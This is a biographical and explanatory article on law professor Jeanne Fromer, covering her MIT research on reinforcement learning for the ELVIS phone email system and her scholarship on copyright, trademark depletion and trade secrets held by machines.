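# Jeanne C. Fromer: From Computer Science to Intellectual Property Law

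## Education, early AI research and legal career

Jeanne C. Fromer is the Walter J. Derenberg Professor of Intellectual Property Law at New York University (NYU) and a vice dean of its law school. She trained as a computer scientist and did graduate research in artificial intelligence before she turned to law.

Fromer works on four branches of intellectual property, the body of law that gives exclusive rights over creations, inventions, brand names and business secrets. Copyright is a long but limited right against copying original expression, such as text, images, music and software code. A patent is a shorter exclusive right that the government grants over an invention in exchange for public disclosure of how it works. A trademark is a word, symbol or design that buyers use to identify who makes a product. A trade secret is valuable information that is not generally known and that its holder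 makes reasonable efforts to keep secret.

Fromer earned her bachelor's degree in computer science in 1996 from Barnard College, part of Columbia University. She graduated at the top of her class, according to *Introducing Jeanne Fromer*, a 2013 profile in NYU's *The Law School Magazine*. She went on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a master's in electrical engineering and computer science, with graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation and AT&T Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, where she also worked. *Jeanne Fromer*, a biography from the Engelberg Center, the NYU research center she co-directs, lists her fields at the time as artificial intelligence and computational linguistics. A more recent biography, the Copyright Society's *Jeanne Fromer*, adds machine learning (building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing every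 rule by hand), which her 1998 publications support.

### A telephone agent for email

Fromer's master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Discourse Strategies in a Spoken Dialogue System* (1998), gives the full account of the research on ELVIS ("EmaiL Voice Interactive System"), a program that read people their email over the phone. Robert Berwick supervised the thesis at MIT, and Fromer credits Marilyn Walker of AT&T with guiding her through two years of work. *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, an August 1998 conference paper by Walker, Fromer and Narayanan, covers the same project more briefly.

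After a caller gave a name, ELVIS fetched the inbox and announced the number of messages. The caller could ask for a summary, select messages by sender, subject or order of arrival, switch between all messages and only the new ones, or hang up. To find out what callers would want, the researchers had first run a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person plays the machine. Six email users phoned the "wizard" over three hours, and the researchers drew the list of functions from transcripts of the 15 conversations.

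ELVIS was a state machine. Each state had its own prompts, a small grammar of phrases that the speech recognizer would accept, and rules for moving to the next state. ELVIS built its sentences from templates with blanks for names, numbers and message text.

The researchers wanted ELVIS to learn how to conduct the conversation. Such a system can usually meet a request in several ways, and earlier designers had chosen among them by rules of thumb. Fromer and her co-authors built alternatives into ELVIS at three points.

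- Control of the call. With the System-Initiative strategy, ELVIS led the caller through one small step at a time, so that someone who wanted Kim's messages had to say "Read", then "Sender", then "Kim". With Mixed-Initiative, ELVIS announced that it had the mail and waited, and the caller could make the whole request in one sentence.
- Summaries of a folder. Summarize-System picked sender or subject according to context: in a folder that held only Kim's messages it went by subject, since a list of senders would add nothing. Summarize-Choice asked the caller which to use, and Summarize-Both gave both.
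- Reading, when several messages matched a request. Read-First listed them and went straight on to read the first. Read-Summarize-Only listed them and stopped. Read-Choice-Prompt listed them and told the caller what to say to hear each one.

### Turning satisfaction into a score

The data came from two rounds of phone calls. In the first, 36 summer interns at AT&T, half of them using the System-Initiative version and half the Mixed-Initiative one, each carried out three tasks, producing 108 dialogues. In the second, 31 MIT students tried out the summary and reading strategies, using System-Initiative throughout. Each student began with a tutorial call, and the round produced 124 dialogues, for a total of 232. In a typical exercise, the caller was at home in the morning, knew that Kim had promised a message about a meeting, and had to find out when and where the meeting was. Fromer's acknowledgments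 thank the volunteers for their time "after I cornered them and pitifully begged for their assistance".

After each task the caller filled in a web form. Part of it asked for the facts the caller had been sent to find, and the researchers compared these answers with a key. Their measure of agreement was the kappa statistic:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of answers that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The rest of the form was a satisfaction survey. Its questions included how well ELVIS had understood the caller, how easy the task was, whether the pace was right, and whether the caller would use such a system again. Most answers ranged from "almost never" to "almost always". The researchers converted the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and added them up.

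The survey total showed how much a caller had liked a call but not which features of the call were responsible. For that the researchers used PARADISE, an evaluation method that Walker and other colleagues had published in 1997. It is a linear regression, with the satisfaction total as the quantity to predict and the measurements from each call as the predictors: time taken, number of turns, silences, requests for help, interruptions, recognition errors, task success. Walker and colleagues ended up with three that mattered:

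Performance = 0.47 × recognition + 0.21 × completion − 0.15 × elapsed time

Recognition is the average share of the caller's meaning that ELVIS picked up. "Read my messages from Kim" contains two concepts, so if the recognizer caught only "read", the score for that utterance was 0.5. Completion records whether the caller believed the task was done. PARADISE first puts all the measures on a common scale, so the size of each weight shows how much that factor matters. Speech recognition had by far the largest weight. Callers' satisfaction tracked their belief that they had finished. Kappa, which measures whether they had the right answers, added nothing significant and was left out of the equation. The equation accounts for only 38 percent of the variance in satisfaction.

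In the thesis, Fromer fitted a longer equation, with six predictors, to all 232 dialogues. It accounts for about as much of the variance (37 percent). Satisfaction rose with the number of turns ELVIS took and with the number of times it rejected what the caller had said, results Fromer calls "nonintuitive". She suggests that these factors may trade off against others in the equation, or that rejections may have worked as a kind of help message, but leaves the question for later research.

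### How ELVIS learned from the score

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct behavior. It suited this problem because nobody knew in advance which strategies were best, so nobody could supply the correct examples. Each call's performance score became the value of the state in which that call ended. An algorithm then worked backward from the endings to the points where ELVIS had used one strategy or another, and estimated how much each strategy was worth there. The main algorithm, Q-learning, rests on this equation:

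U(a, S) = R(S) + Σ M(a, S, S′) × max U(a′, S′)

U(a, S) is the utility of using strategy *a* in state S. R(S) is any reward for being in state S. M is the probability that strategy *a* leads from S to a next state S′, which the researchers estimated from logs of real calls. The last term is the utility of the best strategy in S′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The computer repeated the calculation until the values changed by less than 5 percent of the range of performance scores.

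In an example from the thesis, a state leads half the time to an ending worth 0.9 and half the time to one worth −0.3, so its utility is 0.3. If two different strategies both lead into that state, both receive the same 0.3, and any difference between them is lost. This was a problem for ELVIS because the call returned to the same top-level menu whichever summary the caller heard. Fromer therefore made every later state include a record of the strategies already in use, so that two calls at the same menu counted as different states if they had used different strategies to get there. She also separated the states by how many of a task's two parts the caller had finished, reasoning that a summary serves a different purpose at the start of a task than at the end.

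The scarcity of data affected the choice of algorithm. Some reinforcement learning methods update only the states that a given call passes through, and they need a large number of calls before their estimates stabilize. Other researchers had simulated callers to make up for the shortage. Fromer used only real callers, so she chose Q-learning and a close relative, adaptive dynamic programming, both of which spread each new result through the whole set of states. The two methods gave almost identical answers.

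The conference paper used only the score at the end of the call and set R(S) to zero for every state. In the thesis, Fromer also tried local rewards, which gave each state along the way its own value. She calculated these values with a similar equation covering recognition, turns, rejections and progress on the task.

| Choice | Conference paper | Thesis, final score only | Thesis, with local rewards |
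|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the call | System-Initiative | System-Initiative | System-Initiative |
| Summaries | Summarize-System | Summarize-System | Summarize-Both |
| Reading | Read-First | Read-Summarize-Only | Read-First at the start of a task, Read-Choice-Prompt later |

The paper's best-supported finding is that System-Initiative outperformed Mixed-Initiative. After 108 dialogues its utility was 0.249, against −0.174 for Mixed-Initiative, and the gap was visible within the first 50. System-Initiative did better even though its calls were longer, averaging 329 seconds against 289, and callers had to speak about 26 times instead of 18. The recognizer was much more accurate with one-word answers (a recognition score of 0.88 against 0.72), and callers who had no prompts to follow fell silent more often. Fromer expected that people might come to prefer mixed initiative with better speech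 technology or more practice, and she did not conclude that it was worse in general.

The other two choices are less certain. For reading, the paper estimated Read-First at 0.21 and the alternatives at 0.08 and 0.07, and suggested that little was lost by starting to read, since a caller could always interrupt. In the thesis, using only the final score, Read-Summarize-Only did slightly better, by as little as 0.220 to 0.217 once both parts of the task were done. The results may differ because the scoring equations did. The statistics for the paper's equation match the 108 calls of the first experiment, while the thesis used all 232. Adding local rewards also changed the best strategy for summaries. Fromer considered the results with local rewards the most reliable, because nearly all of those estimates had stabilized by the end of the data and many of the others had not. If she was right,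 the paper chose the wrong strategy for summaries, and its choice for reading was right only at the start of a task.

The second experiment is also hard to interpret. The thesis gives callers' average ratings for pairs of strategies, such as Read-First with Summarize-System, so readers cannot tell which strategy in a pair was responsible for its ratings. The satisfaction totals for the three pairs were also close, between 27.3 and 28.9.

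Walker and colleagues point to other limits. All the callers were novices, whose preferences might change with use, and ELVIS learned only after the calls ended, from their records. Fromer's last chapter sketches how it might learn while in service, mainly by replacing measures that needed a human transcriber with ones the computer could take automatically, such as the speech recognizer's confidence scores. Walker continued the project, and a later article, *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, describes training on 219 dialogues and then testing the learned strategy on 18 more. The 1998 work had not included such a test.

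### From programming to law

In its 2013 profile, The Law School Magazine compared Fromer's MIT software to a rudimentary version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. Fromer told the magazine that she had loved computer science but was less interested in the daily work of encoding an algorithm and "finding missing semicolons in debugging code" than in the big picture.

She then earned a law degree (JD) from Harvard Law School in 2002, graduating magna cum laude. She was articles and commentaries editor of the *Harvard Law Review*. NYU Law's announcement of her appointment (2012) also mentions editorial work on the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*. After graduating, she joined the intellectual property practice of Hale and Dorr, a Boston firm that is now WilmerHale.

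Fromer then held two clerkships. A judge's law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who works closely with the judge, often for a year, researching the law, writing memoranda on pending cases and drafting opinions. Fromer clerked in 2003 for Judge Robert Sack of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, and then for Justice David Souter of the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2005. The George W. Bush Library's *Law Clerks Report by Justice*, an official list dated November 18, 2005, names her (as "Jeannie C.") as a Souter clerk for 2005 and gives Sack as her previous judge. *Where are they now?*, a ten-year retrospective on that term's clerks from the legal blog Excess of Democracy, gives the same term.

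Supreme Court justices choose most of the cases they hear, so their clerks have the extra duty of advising on which to take. Princeton's *Alumni Spotlight*, which profiled clerks from the same term, lists this duty along with preparing the justice for cases and drafting opinions. Jeffrey Pojanowski, one of those clerks, described the role as "somewhere between research assistant and a less-experienced interlocutor". John Roberts succeeded William Rehnquist as chief justice at the start of that term, and Samuel Alito replaced Sandra Day O'Connor in the middle of it.

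Clerking turned Fromer toward a university career. "Legal research and scholarship lit up more areas of my brain," she told The Law School Magazine. By the time of the blog's retrospective, three of Souter's four clerks from the 2005 term were law professors.

Before her first faculty post, Fromer held research fellowships with Yale Law School's Information Society Project and at NYU, where she was an Alexander Fellow in 2006–07. She began teaching at Fordham University School of Law in 2007. In 2011 she and Oren Bar-Gill received the first Young Scholars Medals of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential restatements of American law. She is now an elected member of the institute and an adviser on its restatement of copyright.

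Fromer was a visiting professor at NYU in the spring of 2012, and NYU hired her permanently that fall. Richard Revesz, then dean, called her "a highly original and productive scholar". She has also been a visiting professor at Harvard and Stanford. She received NYU's Podell Distinguished Teaching Award in 2023, and she now holds the Derenberg chair and is vice dean. She has also written about artificial intelligence as a legal scholar, most directly in two 2019 articles, one on trade secrets and the other on copyright.

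## Work on creativity and trademarks, and the open casebook

Fromer became known for articles about why people create and how intellectual property law should respond. She and her NYU colleague Barton Beebe later studied whether American businesses are running out of good brand names, and that work led her to appear before Congress.

### Why a copyright is easier to get than a patent

In *A Psychology of Intellectual Property* (2010), Fromer asked why a copyright is far easier to get than a patent, even though one clause of the US Constitution lets Congress grant both for the same purpose, to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts".

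A patent applicant must satisfy an examiner that the invention is new, has a specific use, and would not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. For a copyright, an author needs only originality. The Supreme Court held in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory, that this means the author must have created the work independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The directory, an alphabetical list of names, towns and numbers, failed the test, but few works do. A work does not even have to be new. In Judge Learned Hand's example, a man who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having come across it would hold a copyright in his version.

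Fromer found a common explanation for the gap incomplete. Lawyers often say patents should be harder to get because they are stronger rights. A copyright stops only copying, while a patent holder can also stop someone who came up with the same invention independently. Fromer points out that Congress could just as well have made patents weaker and easier to get, or copyrights stronger and harder to get. She was also unsatisfied with the idea that people can judge inventions objectively but not art. She cites studies in which people agreed about the merit of art, music and literature as much as they did about scientific articles or medical diagnoses.

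Her own explanation comes from the psychology of creativity. She turned to it because industries and firms vary so much that researchers had not been able to measure reliably how patents and copyrights affect innovation. They could, however, study how people create and which creations other people value.

The psychologists she relies on divide creative work into finding a problem and solving it. Gutenberg found a problem when he set out to print on paper by machine. He solved a crucial part of it at a wine harvest, when he saw that pressing paper could work like pressing grapes. An artist's problem is less obvious, and involves choosing an experience or theme to express and the materials to express it with. Picasso, for example, chose the bombing of Guernica as a theme.

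Fromer first claims that people value the solution more in an invention and the problem more in a work of art. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin are famous for their polio vaccines, though others had surely seen the need for one already. For art, she relies mainly on a study by Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who followed 31 art students for 18 years. They put 27 objects in a studio, including a bunch of grapes, a brass horn and a gearshift, and told the students to draw any they liked. Some students chose quickly and spent most of their time drawing. Others handled more of the objects, picked unusual ones and took longer to settle on a composition. Art experts judged the second group's drawings more original, and years later those students had more successful careers. The study was small, but Fromer cites similar results for poetry and creative writing.

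Her second claim is that people like newness, but only in moderation. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton analyzed 15,618 themes from the classical repertoire, which account for more than 99 percent of the classical music people listen to. The more original a theme's melody, the more often musicians performed and recorded it, up to a point after which its popularity fell sharply. The composer Harry Partch went well past that point. He devised a scale of 43 tones, had to build instruments that could play it, and needed about a year to train an orchestra.

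Fromer argues that people accept new technology much more readily than new art, as long as the technology is useful and easy to use. The telephone, for example, changed personal communication within a decade. Her evidence for this claim is weaker than her evidence about art, because it consists of historical examples and a few consumer surveys.

If both claims are right, the law fits them well. An inventor gets a patent for solving a problem in a way that goes well beyond earlier ones. Nobody can patent a perpetual motion machine, because it solves nothing. The Supreme Court also refused a patent on a process for making a steroid with no known use, even though similar steroids inhibited tumors in mice. An author gets a copyright for making personal choices, and the work needs very little newness. On this view, the second person to write Keats's ode deserves a copyright because he found the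 poem's theme for himself, while the makers of the telephone directory had no personal theme to express. Fromer thought lawmakers probably didn't have any of this psychology in mind.

But she used it to oppose several proposals for reform. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein wanted to give more original works more protection, and Joseph Scott Miller wanted a copyright test closer to nonobviousness. Fromer argued that if artists responded by making stranger work, most people would like it less. Her argument assumes that artists adjust their work to a legal threshold that almost everything passes. Yet Fromer reports evidence that creative people feel compelled to create whether or not the law protects them. She answers that publishers, distributors and other backers still need protection from copying before they will invest. That is a reason to have copyright, but it does not show that a higher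 threshold would change what artists make.

Fromer, a former programmer, chose source code as a leading example of a work that is "an uneasy fit" in copyright law. Programmers mostly write code to make a machine do something, so its value lies in the problem it solves. One remedy would be to leave such work to patent law, but she worried that patents require more newness than most of it has. She therefore suggested a form of protection that would depend on how well the work solves its problem, with a lower requirement for newness. Jazz and avant-garde art fit copyright badly because their audiences want a great deal of newness, so a higher copyright threshold might make sense for them.

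### Credit as an incentive

Studying the psychology of creativity led Fromer to ask what creators want in return for their work. American courts usually justify intellectual property on utilitarian grounds. The prospect of earning money from exclusive rights encourages people to create, and the public gets more books and inventions. A rival tradition, more influential in Europe, holds that creators have moral rights in their work, either because they labored on it or because it is part of who they are (the personhood theory).

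Scholars tend to side with either utilitarian or moral-rights theories of intellectual property. Fromer argued in *Expressive Incentives in Intellectual Property* (2012) that utilitarians should consider moral rights because creators believe in them. If creators want recognition as well as money, the law can encourage more work by offering both, and recognition may burden the public less. Fromer calls such offers "expressive incentives". She remained a utilitarian and would protect creators' labor and personhood only where the public gained more than it lost.

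Fromer's evidence ranges from psychological research to novelists' accounts of why they write. People come to feel that a thing is theirs, whoever legally owns it, when they control it, know it intimately and put something of themselves into it. Surveys of inventors find that they care a great deal about prestige and the satisfaction of the work. Even among authors who gave up some of their rights, nearly all wanted credit. By 2004, about 98 percent of those who used Creative Commons' standard licenses, which let others reuse their work, had chosen to require it. Fromer acknowledged that creators' statements about their own motives may be self-serving, and that nobody had yet done a comprehensive study.

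She also drew on Paul Robinson and John Darley's argument that a criminal code deters crime better when its punishments match the community's sense of what offenders deserve. Fromer reasoned that an incentive likewise has to match what creators care about. She noted that an incentive can motivate only people who know it exists, whereas criminal law applies even to people who have never heard of it.

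Fromer thought the most promising reform was giving creators credit, or attribution. A US patent must name the inventors even when their employer owns it. Copyright law gives authors no general right to credit, apart from a narrow right for visual artists whose works exist in fewer than 200 copies. When employees create something as part of their jobs, the employer counts as the author, and the copyright registration does not name the employees. Works made for hire, which include these works, accounted for 40 percent of registrations in 1955, and Fromer thought the share had probably grown. Adding the creators' names to the registration would cost very little, but requiring credit for every use of any part of a work could be expensive, so she suggested looking for a clear rule between the two.

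Fromer saw an expressive incentive in the length of copyright, which in most cases is the author's life plus 70 years. Stieg Larsson finished his trilogy of crime novels about a year before he died, so its copyright will last just over 70 years. J.D. Salinger lived for 59 years after publishing *The Catcher in the Rye*, which gives that novel 129 years. Such differences make little sense as payment for the value of a book. Fromer interpreted the life-based term as a signal to authors that the law is protecting them personally, for as long as they live. In an experiment by Avishalom Tor and Dotan Oliar, people preferred a term of life plus a number of years to a comparable fixed one. Tor and Oliar's explanation was that people overestimate how long they will live, which Fromer considered complementary to her own.

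She was more cautious about rules that let artists forbid changes to their work or that stop artists from signing away their rights. She expected these rules to conflict with the law's utilitarian aims.

One objection is that companies, not individuals, own most valuable intellectual property. In one study Fromer cites, inventors had assigned more than 85 percent of patents to a company by the time the patents were issued. She replied that employees still need a reason to put effort into creative work, and that some companies already give their most productive inventors awards. The law can also divide the rights between employee and employer. For some works in China, the employee keeps the right to credit and the employer holds all the other rights.

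Christopher Sprigman, Christopher Buccafusco and Zachary Burns raised a harder objection. In their experiments, creators would license their work for much less money if they received credit, which supports Fromer's premise. Yet the three tentatively opposed a legal right to credit. People often demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it, so creators who started out with a right to credit might ask too much for it, and fewer deals would go through.

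Fromer answered that this left out how credit helps persuade people to create and publish. It also overlooked employees and contractors, who often negotiate before the work exists. Neither side had measured how a right to credit would affect the amount people create. Fromer described her recommendations as tentative and was planning experiments on incentives with Buccafusco and Sprigman.

### Running out of trademarks

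In *Are We Running Out of Trademarks?* (2018), Beebe and Fromer concluded that the supply of names that businesses find attractive can run out. American trademark law has long assumed that good names will never run out, because businesses can choose from a huge stock of existing words or invent new ones. Beebe and Fromer examined three kinds of attractive names: standard English words, short invented words that English speakers can pronounce, and common American surnames. According to The Fashion Law's *A Slew of New Brand Names Raises the Question*, their data covered the 6.7 million applications filed with the US Patent and Trademark Office from 1985 through 2016 and 300,000 marks already registered by 1985.

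Beebe and Fromer describe two problems that they say are getting worse. Depletion means that fewer and fewer potential trademarks remain unclaimed, and congestion means that more and more owners claim the same mark. Congestion is possible because unrelated businesses, such as Delta Air Lines and the faucet maker Delta, can often share a name if buyers are unlikely to confuse them.

Beebe and Fromer found that only three of the 1,000 most frequently used English words ("although", "showed" and "seemed") did not appear in any active registered trademark, NYU Law reported in *An Inconvenient (Intellectual Property) Truth*. A registration covers particular goods or services, so the other 997 words are not off limits to new businesses. But Beebe and Fromer also found that applicants were increasingly settling for second-best names, yet the trademark office was refusing a growing share of applications.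 They warned that new businesses would find it harder to enter a market and that shoppers would have to work harder to find what they wanted.

In *Does Running Out of (Some) Trademarks Matter?* (2018), Stanford law professor Lisa Larrimore Ouellette accepted that short, common words were becoming scarce but questioned whether the law should change in response. She wrote that depletion and congestion might have benefits as well as costs, and she wanted concrete evidence of both before any significant reform. A count of claimed words cannot settle the question because it does not measure what a business loses by using its second choice of name. In their 2021 book chapter, *The Problems of Trademark Depletion and Congestion*, Beebe and Fromer described both problems as severe and proposed several changes to trademark law and policy.

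By then they had taken their findings to Congress, which was also worried about fraud. An American trademark registration generally requires that the mark be used in business, and some applicants had been submitting fake evidence of use. Each false registration can keep a name from a business that would use it. In December 2019 Beebe and Fromer gave a Senate subcommittee a joint statement on fraudulent trademarks, depletion and "clutter" on the trademark register. Fromer also testified before the House of Representatives about depletion and fraud in connection with the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, according to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists. According to the Copyright Society's biography, she has also helped Congress draft trademark legislation.

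Beebe and Fromer had called for a mix of reforms to deal with depletion and congestion, but the act Congress passed in December 2020 was narrower. It created two procedures through which anyone can ask the Patent and Trademark Office to cancel a registration for goods or services on which the owner never used the mark, or had not used it by the date the law required. It also let the office set shorter deadlines for applicants and made it easier for trademark owners to obtain injunctions. Canceling unused registrations can free some names, but it does nothing about depletion caused by businesses that use their marks. It also does little about congestion, because many owners may be using the same word legitimately.

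### The casebook and law reform

Sprigman, who had disagreed with Fromer about credit, became her co-author on *Copyright Law: Cases and Materials*. It is a casebook, the standard type of textbook in American law schools, and consists mainly of edited court opinions, with explanations and questions for students. Fromer and Sprigman give it away, though commercial casebooks often cost more than $200. Anyone can reprint the opinions, because American judges hold no copyright in them, so the editors' contribution is selecting, cutting and explaining them.

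More than 105 law schools around the world use the book, according to the Copyright Society's biography of Fromer, which mentions a 2023 award and so dates from that year or later. The Federation of American Scientists' biography gives a figure of over 50 schools and the Engelberg Center's gives 65, but these counts are probably older.

The Engelberg Center, which Fromer co-directs, focuses on innovation law and policy. Its work includes Corpus, an online archive where anyone can read legal scholarship without a subscription. Corpus includes the 2010 article on creativity and the trademark study.

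Fromer received her medal from the American Law Institute the year after the creativity article appeared. As an adviser on the institute's restatement of copyright, she reviews drafts by a team of scholars that Sprigman leads. Judges often consult restatements when deciding what the law is, though restatements are not themselves law. The US Supreme Court has cited Fromer's scholarship on intellectual property.

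## Trade secrets held by machines

When Fromer began teaching a course on trade secrets at NYU, she told students that the subject mattered less for software than for other industries. By the fall of 2018 she had changed her mind. She said at a conference that NYU Law covered that companies were collecting far more data and could use cloud computing to hide their software from competitors, which had made secrecy an attractive way to protect the software.

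In *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, Fromer (2019) used that observation to argue for changing the law. The article appeared in the *NYU Law Review* in October 2019, a month before the one on machines and copyright. Fromer claimed that computers had made secrets so easy to keep that trade secret law now protected software companies too strongly, to the detriment of competitors and anyone who might have built on their work.

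### Willy Wonka's workforce

The title refers to an earlier book chapter, *Trade Secrecy in Willy Wonka's Chocolate Factory* (2011), in which Fromer read Roald Dahl's *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* as a story about trade secrets. In the novel, rival candy makers send spies to work for Willy Wonka and soon sell his ice cream that never melts. Wonka fires all his workers and shuts the factory, then reopens it with the Oompa-Loompas, a tribe of tiny people whom he pays in cacao beans and chocolate. They live in the factory, so they have no chance to leak a recipe, and no spy could pass for one of them.

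Dahl had real candy makers to draw on. Cadbury used to send new chocolate bars to his boarding school for the boys to rate. Cadbury and its rival Rowntree placed so many moles in each other's factories that their spying became legendary, according to a history of the industry that Fromer cites. The American company Mars blindfolded outside contractors on their way to a repair. Forrest Mars, who built up the company, never sought patents on its machinery, because a patent would have described the machines to competitors and expired after about two decades.

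Fromer's 2019 article describes computers "filled with software and fed on data" as the new Oompa-Loompas because they stay on the premises and work without revealing secrets to outsiders. She notes that readers today would consider Dahl's original depiction of the tribe racist, since it presents them as African Pygmies whom Wonka treats as slaves. She uses the comparison only to discuss secrecy.

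### Three limits on a trade secret

A trade secret has no expiry date, unlike a patent or a copyright. Its holder can sue anyone who acquires, uses or discloses it by improper means, such as trespass, fraud or bribery, or who breaks a duty to keep it confidential. Means can be improper even if they are otherwise lawful. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that photographing a DuPont plant from the air during its construction was an improper way to learn the company's secrets.

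Such a right could last forever, but Fromer points to three legitimate ways around it:

- Independent discovery. Anyone who works out the same information alone may use it.
- Reverse engineering. A competitor may buy a product and work backward to the method behind it.
- General knowledge and skill. Employees who change jobs must leave specific confidential information behind, but they may use the expertise they gained. Without this freedom, one court wrote, people who changed jobs would have to give themselves "a prefrontal lobotomy".

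Competitors who learn a secret in these ways can offer cheaper or better versions of the product. They usually have to spend considerable time and money first, so the original company keeps a head start. In a historical study that Fromer cites, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort found that this head start shrank from an average of 33 years at the beginning of the twentieth century to 3.4 years in its second half. They attributed the change partly to knowledge and skills moving between firms.

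For decades, software was hard to keep secret. Companies mostly sold object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, rather than the source code that programmers write and read. But an expert could work backward from object code to an approximation of the source. Many companies therefore relied on patents or copyright, and some banned reverse engineering in their licenses. Then two Supreme Court decisions made broad software patents harder to get, which gave companies another reason to prefer secrecy.

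### How machines weaken the limits

Fromer describes three changes in computing that undermine these limits. An imaginary airline can illustrate all three, though Fromer mentions customer-service software only briefly. The airline used to employ 2,000 customer-service agents. It has now trained a model on ten years of recorded calls. The model runs on the airline's own servers and answers nearly every customer.

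With cloud computing, most of the software runs on the provider's machines instead of the user's. A passenger who writes to an airline that uses such software sees only a text box and a reply. A rival airline can send questions too, but it never receives object code to take apart. The airline no longer needs a license term that forbids reverse engineering, because the technology already prevents it. Fromer considers this secrecy stronger than secrecy by contract, since people can break a contract.

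Machine learning makes the recorded calls and the model the most valuable parts of the system, and Fromer argues that competitors can get neither. Few companies have the customers or the money to gather comparable data, which practically rules out independent discovery. Reverse engineering would not work either, she writes, because finished software does not contain the data used to build it, and a model is too complex to convert back into even a rough version of that data. The airline can also keep the model in-house. In a footnote, she acknowledges that researchers had nonetheless reverse engineered a limited set of models that accepted incomplete inputs and gave a confidence level with each prediction.

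Fromer's argument here combines two obstacles, cost and secrecy. A small airline that cannot afford to collect ten years of calls would still be at a disadvantage without trade secret law.

Automation reduces what employees can take with them when they leave. The airline's agents had learned which offers calm an angry passenger, and those who left for another airline took that skill along. When a model does this work, there are no agents to take the skill to a competitor. Fromer recognizes that the people who build such systems can still leave, but there are fewer of them. They may also know much less about the work than the agents did, since the model learned from data. She considered automation the least advanced of the three trends. She cites a McKinsey forecast that up to a third of American workers would lose their jobs to automation by 2030, but McKinsey also found that less than 5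 percent of jobs could be fully automated at the time.

Fromer worried that these changes would make secrets permanent, slow innovation and keep new competitors out. Her main evidence was that the software industry innovated rapidly in the decades when its secrets were hard to keep. Many scholars credit reverse engineering and job changes for that pace, but she did not measure how much either contributed.

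### Remedies and their costs

Fromer warns that ending trade secret protection for this information would not make it public. If an employee sold the airline's model to a rival, the airline could no longer sue for misappropriation, but it would still have no duty to show the model to anyone.

She thought some companies might never create the information at all, which could leave society worse off. Others might turn to patents, which she would welcome because patents require disclosure and expire. The rest would keep their secrets and guard them more heavily, since companies now need to take only reasonable precautions because they can go to court if those fail, and they would lose that option.

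Fromer suggests that even this extra spending might be useful, since it would divert money that leading companies could otherwise use to pull further ahead. This is one of the article's weaker arguments, because the spending would not make the secrets any easier to discover, as she concedes, and the leading companies can best afford it.

A disclosure law would open up more information, since it could require companies to reveal source code, training data or models where secrecy was holding back competition. But regulators can demand only what they know exists, and a company that expects to have to publish its model may decide not to build it. Disclosure can also threaten privacy. The airline's recordings, for example, would be full of passengers' names and travel plans. Buccafusco and colleagues (2025) also describe what they call trade secrecy's information paradox, which is that it is hard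 to know whether a secret deserves protection without first revealing it. They doubt that any politically feasible set of tools can easily solve it.

Fromer's middle ground is compulsory licensing. The airline would have to let competitors use its secret information for a fee. Someone would have to set a price that rewarded the airline enough without shutting its competitors out. The regulator would again need to know that the secret existed.

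Courts could also narrow the definition of misappropriation, perhaps allowing some hacking of secrets that nobody could otherwise discover. Fromer found it hard to say which intrusions to allow without offending the commercial ethics that trade secret law is supposed to promote. Another option is to require stricter precautions before a secret qualifies for protection. Companies would then spend more on security and possibly less on innovation. Companies that already run everything on their own servers might meet the stricter requirement easily.

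If these changes would do more harm than good, Fromer would leave trade secret law as it is and use antitrust law against companies that misuse secrecy to suppress competition. She does not name any drawback specific to antitrust or say how a court would recognize such misuse. Whatever the remedy, she wants lawmakers to target only the excessive secrecy she describes, since a broader change could affect other kinds of secrets in unexpected ways.

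She also thought the market might correct itself, as it had before. Early computer companies sold software bundled with hardware and relied heavily on secrecy, then relied on it much less once they began selling software separately. By 2019, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were letting outside developers use their vision, language and speech systems over the internet. If every airline could rent the same language system, a small one could compete without collecting all the data itself. The providers could also learn from their many customers what to improve, though the workings of their systems would remain secret from the airlines.

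### Responses and later evidence

The law professor Camilla Hrdy discussed a draft of the article in *Fromer: Machines as Keepers of Trade Secrets*, a May 2019 post on the blog Written Description. She largely agreed with the draft, including that "we should be a little worried". She singled out the passage on automation and connected it to Fromer's earlier work on the disclosures that patents require.

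Hrdy later gave a strong reason to doubt part of Fromer's technical case. In *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025), she wrote that generative AI models, which produce text, images or code, are "highly vulnerable" to reverse engineering. Her example was distillation, which uses a large, expensive model to build a smaller, cheaper one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had accused the makers of the DeepSeek model of doing this, but DeepSeek's makers said they had developed their model independently. Distillation does not require access to the original model's code or data, so a rival of the imaginary airline could collect thousands of replies from the airline's model and train its own model on them.

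The law may still stop the rival. OpenAI's terms of use appear to forbid distillation, and Hrdy notes that courts in software cases have treated data scraping as an improper means of acquiring trade secrets, especially where a contract prohibited it. In a 2024 talk that Rutgers summarized, she argued that companies can combine secrecy with contracts to protect their technology long after it has in fact stopped being secret. Her argument supports Fromer's concern about excessive protection, but it gives contracts a larger role than Fromer expected. It also weakens Fromer's hope that the market would correct itself. According to Rutgers, Hrdy found that the terms of companies like OpenAI contain noncompete provisions, so a business can rent a powerful model but isn't free to build a competing one.

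Fromer's claim about training data was also too strong. Researchers have since shown that language models memorize some of their training text and that people can recover passages of it, sometimes word for word. But a competitor who recovered some passages would still be far from having the whole collection, and would not know how the developer had selected and filtered the rest. In the airline's case, the more immediate danger might be to passengers, if the model repeated private details from their calls.

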